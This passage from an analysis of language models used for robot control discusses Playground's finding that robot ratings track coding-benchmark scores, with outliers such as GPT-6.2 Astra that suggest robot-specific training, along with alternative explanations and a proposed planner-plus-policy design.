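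Playground suspects that AI companies are fine-tuning their language models for robots. It compared 21 language models and found that those with higher scores on 13 coding benchmarks usually have higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 above. These gaps barely change after also accounting for general intelligence. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than an earlier Gemini 4 model, but its robot rating is only 70 points higher.

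Special training for robots would explain that pattern and bring the account closer to Benaich's. But Playground inferred this by ruling out two alternatives, and it admits that public results cannot identify the cause. Spatial skill, which coding tests hardly measure, is a plausible third explanation. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that people first thought of trying GPT-6 Astra on robots because it had become so good at three-dimensional modelling, including modelling a car's transmission. The demonstration that made the model famous, in which a cheap robot arm painted the Golden Gate Bridge, took an OpenAI robotics employee five iterations.

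The ranking may also be unfair to robot companies. Anyone can buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra and connect it to a $150 robot arm, but outsiders could not run Skild's S1 when it launched. Independent testers therefore could not test whether S1 would beat a language model at potting a plant.

The GPT-2 comparison fits these systems poorly. GPT-2 was weak at almost everything, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra can find a checkmate and play a melody but can't load a washing machine. RoboColiseum's results suggest combining a language model, which would interpret the instruction and plan the steps, with a dedicated policy, which would carry them out. As with π0.7's high-level policy, the language model would run only when the subtask changes, so its slowness would matter much less.
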